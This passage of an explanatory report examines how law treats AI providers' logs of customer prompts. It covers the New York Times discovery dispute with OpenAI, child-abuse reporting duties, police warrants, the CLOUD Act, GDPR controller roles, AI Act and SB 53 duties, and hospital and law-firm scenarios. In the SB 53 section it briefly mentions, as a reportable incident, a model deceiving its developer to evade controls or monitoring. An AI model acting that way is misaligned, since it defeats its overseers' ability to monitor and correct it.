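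OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample, but Wang ordered it to do so in November 2025, and Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists what persuaded Wang: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the publishers could use the text. She also held that conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission.

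Almost no one in the sample was involved in the alleged copying. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, about one in 830,000, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

Removing personal details also proved difficult. News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' motion for sanctions, describes a first version of the logs with more than 19 billion redactions, or nearly a thousand per conversation. Wang called it unusable, and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026. In March, she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

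In a sanctions motion filed on July 9, the publishers allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, and kept deleting after the May 2025 order. They also say OpenAI had to replace over a million conversations in the agreed sample because the originals no longer existed. The court had not ruled on these allegations when both sides asked for summary judgment (a decision without a trial) on September 4. In 2025, OpenAI denied having deleted data in response to the litigation.

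The motion also claims that, shortly after the Times sued, OpenAI searched its API logs for the examples of copying in the complaint. If so, OpenAI used customers' stored text to prepare its own defence, which few API customers would have expected.

*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on November 2 that the summary judgment ruling was still pending. Other developers face similar demands. According to OpenAI, Anthropic was willing to produce five million user conversations in a separate case.

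### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Under section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code, online service providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to police. They must report it as soon as reasonably possible after learning of it, but the law doesn't require them to search for it. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or up to $600,000 if it has fewer.

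After making a report, the provider must preserve the report's contents for one year. In 2024, Congress extended this period from 90 days. Providers may keep the material longer to help reduce child exploitation online.

OpenAI cites the reporting duty as its reason for keeping flagged images for manual review, even under ZDR. Amazon's reason is similar. If Bedrock detects apparent CSAM in an image, AWS may store and review the flagged input or output, but only to determine whether it is CSAM, and may then report it. Detection software makes mistakes, and a false report could put an innocent parent under police investigation over a photo taken for a doctor. A provider that deleted the image immediately would have to decide whether to report it based only on the software's result.

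Human review can also affect whether police need a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court in California ruled that police needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched to known CSAM but that no Google employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have disagreed, so the question is not settled nationally. Neither OpenAI nor Amazon cites the warrant issue as a reason for human review.

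The federal definition of child pornography covers only visual depictions, so it excludes written stories, although these may break a provider's rules. Since 2024, providers must also report apparent child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a child into sexual activity, and a conversation alone could reveal either. They may report crimes that somebody appears to be planning, but they don't have to.

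The exceptions to ZDR that OpenAI and AWS describe apply to images, though AWS's phrase "flagged input" might also include text sent with an image. A classifier could stop a conversation about enticing a child, but under ZDR the provider would delete the text before anyone could judge whether to report it.

These reports far outnumber police requests for data. OpenAI made 75,027 reports to the center in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the same period of 2024.

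### How police obtain logs

Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, American police can get a customer's name, payment details and log-in times with a subpoena. For stored text, they generally need a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause. Courts have had few chances to decide exactly how the Act applies to AI prompts, but OpenAI requires a warrant before it gives content to police. A judge can also forbid the provider from telling the customer about the request.

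In the second half of 2024, governments asked OpenAI for user data 71 times, and OpenAI disclosed information from 132 accounts. The number of requests has probably grown since, because more than a billion people now use OpenAI's models each week. The figures don't show how many requests concerned business customers.

A search warrant that became public in Maine in October 2025 shows how police can use stored prompts. The suspected administrator of child abuse websites told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from Star Trek. Investigators then asked OpenAI who had entered them. A provider can identify a user this way only if it still has the text of the prompts, or at least a fingerprint of it.

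A warrant for the past prompts of a customer with zero data retention (ZDR) would produce little more than account records and metadata. Police can ask a provider to preserve existing records while they apply for a warrant, but that request doesn't require the provider to record future ones. It is less clear whether police could use a wiretap order to make a provider capture a ZDR customer's prompts as they arrive.

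Foreign police have traditionally asked their own government to send a request to the US Justice Department, which can take months. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let their authorities send some orders directly to American companies. Since August 18, 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has allowed authorities in one member state to order a service provider in another to hand over data, usually within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency.

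### Data stored in Europe

The CLOUD Act of 2018 settled a dispute over whether a US warrant could compel Microsoft to hand over emails it stored in Ireland. Under the Act, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data. American authorities still need a warrant or other valid order, and the Act does not give them direct access to servers in Europe.

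Storing a bank's Bedrock logs in a Frankfurt data centre therefore doesn't protect them from American court orders. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. He added that this had not happened so far.

European data-protection law may forbid a transfer that an American court has ordered. The CLOUD Act gives providers a procedure for challenging such orders, but only if the foreign country has an agreement with the United States. The EU has no such agreement, though a provider can still ask the court to weigh the conflict under older legal principles.

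Encryption protects data better than location does if the provider can't use the key. The Act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt data, so a provider without the key could hand over only unreadable text. But a customer-managed key helps less if the provider's monitoring software can use it every day.

### When a company considers calling the police

American law lets a provider disclose content if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. The law does not generally require this, so the provider's staff must make a difficult judgement.

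In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some wanted to alert Canadian police. OpenAI banned the user but did not alert the police, because it decided the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. On February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack and later found that the user had opened a second account. It then changed its criteria for reporting users to the police and said it would have reported the original account under the new ones.

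The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because many people write violent fiction or say things they don't mean, and a low threshold would send police to many harmless users. The employees could read the conversations before deciding. Under Private Safety Processing (PSP), they would have had only a category and a severity, which would rarely be enough to distinguish someone writing fiction from someone planning to kill. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the customer would receive the alert and have to decide whether to call the police.

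### Who must produce logs in the customer's cloud account

A newspaper suing OpenAI might want to read monitoring logs that the bank stores in its own Amazon account under PSP. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had addressed whether a court could order the disclosure of such logs in a suit against the AI developer. The law on whether a court could order a company to hand over the logs is clear for the bank, fairly clear for Amazon and unsettled for OpenAI.

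The newspaper can subpoena the bank, which would have to produce relevant logs unless it persuaded a court that the request was too burdensome or the material was privileged. But the newspaper would need a separate subpoena for each customer. In 2025, a single order to OpenAI covered the prompts of all its ordinary API customers. A similar demand would be much harder if the logs were moved into thousands of customers' accounts.

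The newspaper is unlikely to get customers' content from Amazon because the Stored Communications Act generally bars cloud hosts from giving it to private litigants. The police, however, can serve a warrant on Amazon. Under Justice Department guidance from 2017, prosecutors should normally go to the business customer first, unless that would compromise the investigation. Authorities should likewise normally go to the data controller first under the EU's e-Evidence rules. If police suspected the bank itself, they would probably go to Amazon and ask a judge to keep the warrant secret.

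Whether OpenAI must produce the text depends on whether it has "control" of the text. Some federal courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the documents. Courts in New York have also accepted a practical ability to obtain them. That would help the newspaper, because OpenAI's software can decrypt the logs without the bank's permission each time. OpenAI could reply that its contract lets the software read the logs only for safety checks, and that its staff can't see them at all.

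According to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI told the court in the Times case that it did not have possession, custody or control of ChatGPT Enterprise logs, and the court left Enterprise out of the preservation order. OpenAI also argued that API customers generally direct the retention of their own records, but the court kept the API in the order. Neither decision concerned logs in a customer's own storage. A court that respected the contract would probably tell the newspaper to seek the logs from the bank, but a New York judge could reasonably disagree.

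OpenAI controls its own index and the safety signals it receives, so a court could order it to produce those. It is less clear whether a court could make OpenAI change its software to copy out the prompts. In a comparable case in 2016, the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI withdrew the request after finding another way into the phone, so no appeals court decided the issue.

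Keeping the logs also exposes the bank to legal risk. Once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must keep relevant records, including prompts that would otherwise be deleted after 30 days. If holders of joint accounts sued over the faulty overdraft fee, they could ask for the programmer's conversation with the coding agent, which might show when the bank learned of the fault and how many customers it had overcharged.

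## What data-protection law, AI law and professional rules say about keeping logs

None of the main European or American rules requires a model provider to keep every customer's prompts for 30 days, and none bans it outright. Laws that require logs mostly cover records of events, such as who used a system and when, and they often apply to the customer instead of the provider. Privacy law and professional rules set conditions on keeping the text itself. A bank can probably meet those conditions for most of its work, but a German hospital probably can't meet them for its patients' records.

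| Rule | Effect on logs | Whom it binds | Content or events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Sets conditions | Customers and providers | Anything that includes personal data |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Will require logs | Makers and users of the system | Mainly events |
| EU AI Act, most capable general models | Requires records and reports of serious incidents | Model developers | Incidents |
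| California's SB 53 | Requires reports of critical incidents | Developers of the largest models | Incidents |
| HIPAA, the US health-privacy law | Requires records of system activity, and sets conditions on copies of patient data | Hospitals, insurers and their suppliers | Both |
| US lawyers' confidentiality rules | Set conditions | Lawyers | Content |
| DORA, the EU law on financial firms' technology | Requires logs, and sets conditions on suppliers | Banks and other financial firms | Mainly events |
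| US bank supervisors' guidance | Sets expectations for suppliers | Banks | Both |

The table leaves out court orders and the duty to report child abuse images, either of which can require a provider to keep particular text.

### A 30-day safety log under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to a log if it contains personal data, such as an account holder's name in a test file or even just the programmer's login. Article 5 sets principles that apply to every use of such data. Article 6 lists the legal grounds for using it, and a provider would most likely rely on "legitimate interests" for a safety log.

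Under purpose limitation, an organisation must collect data for a specified purpose and may not then use it for an incompatible one. The bank in the running example sends its file to have a fault fixed, but the provider keeps a copy to catch attackers. The French regulator, CNIL, does not require a compatibility test if the organisation planned the purpose from the start and disclosed it to the people concerned when collecting their data. This helps a provider that announces its log in advance. But the people concerned include the bank's account holders, who have probably never heard of the provider, so the bank would need to explain the log in its own privacy notice.

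Data minimisation is harder to satisfy. Suppose the bank sends 10,000 requests a day and a classifier flags one in 10,000. A 30-day log would hold 300,000 requests, about 30 of them flagged, and the provider would have to justify keeping the rest. The need to connect requests is a good reason to keep some record of the unflagged ones, but the provider should still explain why scores or fingerprints of the text wouldn't be enough.

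The 30-day period is probably the easiest part to defend. The GDPR sets no fixed limit and requires only that organisations keep personal data no longer than they need it. According to Mondaq, CNIL recommends keeping the logs of web-filtering proxies, which control the sites employees can visit, for six months to a year. But a proxy log mainly contains web addresses and times, while a prompt may contain somebody's whole medical history. Longer periods, such as the two years for which Anthropic may keep flagged content, need their own justification.

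Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to protect personal data in proportion to the risk. It mentions encryption but not logs. A provider could cite it to justify keeping logs, because they help the provider notice a stolen key, or to justify not keeping them, because they give an intruder more to steal. The EDPB's 2025 report on language models, written by an outside expert and not the board's official position, warns that logs collected over time can reveal patterns about people and organisations. Safety teams want the logs for much the same reason. The report recommends that providers log as little as possible, encrypt what they keep and monitor who opens it.

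A provider relying on legitimate interests must pass a three-step test, which the EDPB reaffirmed in an April 2026 case digest, according to ZTFR's *Privacy Newsletter May 2026* (2026). The provider must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people whose data is processed must not outweigh it. A provider should pass the first step easily, because the GDPR's recitals give fraud prevention and network security as examples.

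OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder for themselves to argue that keeping readable logs is necessary. The EU's Court of Justice tests necessity by asking whether a company could achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means. Both companies now offer systems in which software checks the logs and staff normally can't read them, so a regulator could reasonably ask why they keep readable copies of other customers' logs. Their best reply is that the alternatives are less effective, since a dishonest customer that holds its own logs can delete them. This reply is more convincing for an unknown new company than for a large bank.

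The last step depends on what people would expect, how sensitive the data is and how well the provider protects it. A short retention period, a ban on training and an unalterable record of staff access all count in the provider's favour. A log of ordinary business text with those protections would probably pass, though a regulator could disagree that the log is necessary. Health data falls under a stricter rule.

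### Whose log is it?

Anthropic describes itself as a processor for its own API. A lawyer for a customer, such as a bank, might object that Anthropic is the controller of the safety log, because it decides why and how to process the data. Anthropic decided to keep the log, chose its purpose, set the 30-day retention period and decided who may read it. The bank can't change any of this, and the log exists partly to catch misuse by customers like the bank.

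The text of the GDPR supports the objection. Under Article 28, a processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions, and one that determines its own purposes counts as a controller for that processing. Under the EDPB's Guidelines 07/2020, the roles depend on what each party actually does, and a contract can help identify the controller but isn't decisive. A processor may settle practical details, but the controller must decide the "essential means", which include which data to use, how long to keep it and who gets access. A provider that requires a 30-day log is deciding these things itself.

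The EDPB's 2025 report gives a similar example, in which a provider of language models may become a controller if it goes beyond the customer's instructions by retaining data for monitoring.

Providers have three main replies. One is that the customer did give an instruction, because it read the terms and chose the model anyway. By accepting Amazon's or Google's terms, for example, a customer instructs the host to store or transfer the data. The EDPB's guidelines offer some support with an example in which the customer of a standard cloud storage service remains the controller even though it could not negotiate the contract. But the storage company in that example has no purposes of its own, unlike a provider looking for attackers.

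Another reply is that a processor has its own duty under Article 32 to keep data secure, and that monitoring for stolen keys is part of the service. This argument is convincing when the log protects the bank's own account, but much less so when the provider uses the log to investigate the bank or to stop an attack on a hospital the bank has never dealt with.

Providers can also point out that the objection would turn every email or cloud company with an abuse team into a controller. But a company can be a processor for one operation and a controller for another, so this result is less absurd than it sounds. CNIL took this approach in its cloud computing guidance of May 28, 2026. According to Gibson Dunn's *Europe* (2026), under that guidance a provider is generally a processor when it delivers the service but may be a controller for security "of" the cloud. DPO Consulting's *GDPR and Cloud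 Computing* (2026) similarly describes a provider as acting on its own behalf where security measures benefit all its customers and it takes no instructions on them.

A provider is therefore best seen as a processor when it answers the prompt or protects the customer's own account, but as a controller when it keeps logs to police misuse in general. No EU court appears to have decided this for AI safety logs. German regulators have spent years on a similar question about Microsoft's office software. Their working group held a series of talks with Microsoft but could not reach a final answer on when the company was a processor and when it was a controller. The data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, HBDI (2025), later examined Microsoft's own responsibility for its "business activities" in a long report.

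Anthropic may still be a controller after the log moves into the bank's cloud account, if it decides what its software looks for there. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a company can be a controller without having access to the data, so this may be true even if no Anthropic employee ever reads a prompt. The two companies might also be joint controllers, since the same scan would warn the bank about stolen keys and help Anthropic find misuse. They would then need an arrangement that divides their duties, including the duty to answer account holders' questions.

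The log can be lawful even if the provider is a controller, but the provider needs its own legal ground, must inform the people in the data unless an exception applies, and must deal with their requests for access or deletion. The bank also needs a legal ground for passing the data to another controller.

In 2022, CNIL set out a procedure for processors that want to reuse customers' data. The customer must check that the new use is compatible with the original one, then give written permission, according to Goodwin's *CNIL Sets Parameters for Processors' Reuse of Data* (2022). A general permission given in advance isn't valid, according to Cooley's *France Issues Processor Guidelines on Reusing Personal Data*, so a clause allowing a provider to use data "to protect its services" might be too vague. According to Pinsent Masons, CNIL accepted that reuse to improve a cloud service could be compatible,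 with suitable safeguards, but thought reuse for sales prospecting most likely wouldn't be. Safety monitoring should be at least as easy to justify as product improvement.

Goodwin notes that California's consumer privacy law lets service providers combine data from several businesses to detect security incidents and fraud. An American provider may therefore regard this use of data as routine, even though a French customer has to give specific permission for it.

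### What European regulators expect customers to check

The bank can't leave these questions to its software supplier. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024), a controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and subprocessor readily available, however low the risk. The processor should supply these details and keep them up to date. The controller also has to check that each company offers sufficient guarantees, checking more closely when the data is riskier, but it doesn't have to collect every contract in the chain.

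The bank therefore needs to know the names of its coding agent's cloud host and model developer, and of any gateway and any contractor that moderates flagged text. The EDPB leaves the final decision on each subprocessor with the controller, even though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms give customers no veto.

Some contracts let a processor depart from the customer's instructions when a law or a government order requires it. In the same opinion, the EDPB does not regard such a clause as an instruction from the customer. A provider that keeps prompts because an American court ordered it to therefore can't use the clause to claim that its European customers told it to.

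Spain's regulator, AEPD (2026), advises organisations to check, before signing a contract, how a provider handles logs, metadata and telemetry (automatic reports on how people use the software) and how long it keeps data. The following month it published guidance on AI agents. Iglesias reports in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that the regulator considers that the roles of controller and processor need specific analysis when an agent uses outside services, and that the controller must document where the data flows.

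Regulators don't object to safety checks themselves. After investigating a chatbot app, the Belgian authority raised concerns that included retention periods, but its list of safeguards to consider included automatic filtering of harmful conversations and strict control over access to chats, according to TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 19 May* (2026).

A customer can check its own AI traffic for abuse. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, lets its staff use GPT@EC, an AI service run by the European Commission. According to EDPS (2026), the cloud hosts' abuse monitoring is switched off, the hosts store neither prompts nor answers, and their contracts bar them from viewing either. Instead, a scanner on the Commission's premises checks all traffic for abuse as it passes through, including traffic to models in the cloud.

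Even this arrangement involves logs. The notice lists prompts, answers and scan results among the data that the Commission collects for audits, encrypted so that not even administrators can read them, and sets a one-year retention period for log files. So the EDPS kept its text out of a supplier's log, but accepted much longer retention inside an EU institution. Most companies couldn't copy the arrangement for a model whose developer insists on doing its own monitoring.

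### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices. A coding agent that fixes overdraft fees isn't high-risk, but the same model would probably count as high-risk if the bank used it to decide who gets a loan.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it is operating. They don't generally have to include the full text of prompts and answers. However, logs from systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features must include the times of each use and the input data that led to a match.

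Article 19 requires the system's maker to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 puts the same duty on the organisation that uses the system. Financial firms keep these logs with the records they already maintain under financial law.

The bank therefore couldn't rely on a model provider's safety log to meet this duty, because the log would normally be deleted after 30 days. The bank could still comply if the provider had zero data retention, because the bank and its software supplier can record the events themselves. They might also store the prompt behind each loan decision so that they could explain the decision later, but they would need to justify keeping that copy under the GDPR.

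These duties don't apply yet. TechGDPR reported that EU negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products. The amendment took effect in July. According to the EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the board was working with the Commission on joint guidelines about how the AI Act and data-protection law interact, and they planned to publish them in 2026.

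### Incident reports in Europe and California

Article 55 of the AI Act, which the postponement doesn't affect, separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

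The Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, gives more specific rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all signed it. Under the code, a developer must make a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. It must keep its records of the incident for at least five years.

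None of this expressly requires a developer to store all its customers' prompts. But a developer can report only the incidents it knows about, and it might struggle to explain how its model contributed to a blackout if it had deleted the conversation. This gives providers a reasonable argument for keeping some conversations. The argument is limited, because the reporting deadlines start only when the developer learns of an incident, and it can also hear of one from customers, victims or security researchers. The Code lists privacy-preserving logging among several ways to monitor a model after release, along with methods such as user feedback and incident forms, and doesn't single out a log of everyone's text.

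The five-year rule also covers much less material than a general log contains. A developer has to preserve the relevant evidence once it discovers an incident. A provider could do that by keeping one account's prompts and deleting everyone else's on schedule.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is narrower. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

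Most of the incidents SB 53 covers involve injury, death or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. An intrusion that hurt nobody, such as the one at Hugging Face, might therefore not be reportable in California.

Like the EU rule, SB 53 does not require developers to store customers' prompts. It expressly requires them to keep only their own records. A developer that redacts part of a safety document before publishing it must keep the unredacted information for five years.

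### Health, legal and banking rules

HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, applies to hospitals, doctors, insurers and their "business associates", the suppliers that handle patient data for them. Each supplier must have a contract called a business associate agreement (BAA). The law's security rule requires all of them to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic patient data. These records must show who opened what, but the rule doesn't require a copy of every prompt.

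A model provider with zero retention still needs a business associate agreement (BAA), because it receives and processes patient data. Encryption doesn't remove the need either. The US health department explained in 2016 that a cloud company storing encrypted patient data is a business associate even if it has no decryption key, so a provider whose staff can't read the logs would still need a BAA.

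A hospital doesn't always need its own business associate agreement (BAA) with a subcontractor, because its supplier can sign one with the subcontractor instead. That may not have been enough for the Bedrock user with health data whom InfoQ quoted in June, because Amazon's terms at the time put Anthropic's processing under Anthropic's own agreement.

A BAA can let an AI provider use patient data for its own "proper management and administration". The provider might argue that this covers safety logs. That reading seems fair for logs that protect the service from attack, but less so for logs used to search generally for misuse, so a hospital should ask for the permitted uses in writing.

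American lawyers must make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to information about their clients. What is reasonable depends on how sensitive the information is, how likely disclosure is, and what extra protection would cost. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies this duty to generative AI. Lawyers need a client's informed consent before they put the client's information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. They must also understand how the tool's provider stores and uses the data.

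The Illinois ARDC is more specific about logs. It considers systems with abuse-monitoring logs disabled or zero data retention "generally more appropriate" for sensitive information, because stored logs might be disclosed. This is advice, so a lawyer could still decide that a log is acceptable for less sensitive work.

Bank supervisors focus on banks' relationships with their suppliers. In June 2023, the three main US banking regulators issued joint guidance under which a bank remains responsible for work it outsources. They expect contracts to address issues such as the supplier's use of the bank's data, its use of subcontractors and the bank's right to audit. The guidance isn't binding law and sets no retention period for prompts. An examiner could still criticise a bank that didn't know its software supplier had agreed on its behalf to logs being kept for 30 days.

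The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to European banks since January 2025. It requires them to log events in their own systems, such as access and changes, and to keep a register of their technology suppliers. Contracts must state where the supplier will process and store data, and for critical functions they must give the bank and its supervisors inspection rights. A model provider can keep prompts and still meet these terms. The bank is more likely to have trouble with a small software supplier that has no inspection rights over the model provider and so can't pass them on.

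### A German hospital

Suppose a German hospital wants a model to summarise discharge letters, which contain patients' names, diagnoses and medicines. The provider of the best available model insists on keeping every prompt and answer for 30 days, and approved staff may read flagged text.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of health data unless a listed exception applies. The exception for medical care should cover the summary, which the provider produces as the hospital's processor. If the provider is a controller for the safety log, it needs a separate exception for that log, and legitimate interests isn't on the list. Another exception covers reasons of substantial public interest, but it needs a basis in EU or national law, and no such law clearly covers a private company's search for misuse. The hospital could ask each patient for explicit consent, but it would need another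 way to produce the letter for those who refused.

The hospital might instead treat the log as one of its own security measures and instruct the provider to keep it. That could work if the provider used the log only to protect the hospital's account, for example by looking for stolen logins, but not if it also compared the letters with other customers' traffic or set its own rules on who could read them.

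German law adds two obstacles. Under section 203 of the criminal code, medical staff can commit a crime by revealing patients' secrets. They may share secrets with an outside supplier only as far as its services require, and must bind the supplier to secrecy. A prosecutor could doubt that summarising a letter requires keeping a safety copy for a month. Section 393 of the fifth book of the social code limits where hospitals in the statutory health system can use cloud services for health data. Broadly, processing must take place in Europe or in a country whose data protection the EU has recognised as adequate, and the provider needs an establishment in Germany and a recognised security attestation. A hospital would struggle to meet these requirements with a model available only through worldwide routing.

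The hospital should therefore not send identifiable letters to this model on the standard terms. It could use an older model with zero retention, or run an open-weight model on its own machines. Customer-held logs with fully automated review might also become acceptable, but only if the contract limited what the software looked for and kept the processing within permitted countries.

Removing names could also help. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that data whose identifying details have been replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But a rare disease and an admission date in a discharge letter may be enough to identify a patient in a small town. The hospital would face less legal risk if it used the new model to write software and tested that software with invented patient data.

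### A US law firm

Suppose a law firm in Chicago gets the same offer. It wants to use the model to review 2,000 supply contracts for a client that is buying a manufacturer. The provider promises that it won't train on the text and will delete it after 30 days unless its systems flag it.

Opinion 512's consent rule for tools that learn doesn't apply merely because the provider keeps a log. The firm still has to read the terms, limit who can use the account and judge whether the log is a reasonable risk for these contracts. The Illinois guidance favours systems without such logs, so the firm should have a reason for choosing one that keeps them, such as noticeably better results on long contracts.

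The lawyers would also worry about privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyer and client from disclosure in court. Lawyers can normally share documents with a supplier without losing privilege if the supplier is bound to confidentiality and is helping with the legal work. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's exchanges with Claude weren't privileged, partly because Anthropic's terms allowed it to disclose them. But the defendant had used Claude on his own initiative, not through a law firm's business account, so the ruling gives the lawyers more reason to check the confidentiality clause than to avoid the model.

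Many corporate clients forbid their law firms to let suppliers keep the clients' documents. A court's protective order may also forbid this for documents received from the other side in a lawsuit. If any of the files contain patient data from a hospital client, the firm is a business associate under HIPAA and needs a business associate agreement (BAA) with the provider.

If none of these limits applies, the firm can use the model for the supply contracts, and it would be sensible to tell the client about the log first. It should decide differently for a client accused of hacking, because it would be sending the model malicious code and stolen passwords as evidence, which a misuse classifier is quite likely to flag. The provider's staff could then read the defence's working papers, and the provider could keep them well beyond 30 days. For that client, the firm should either use a model without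 a log, on terms that don't let the provider keep flagged text, or get the client's specific, informed consent after explaining who might read the file.
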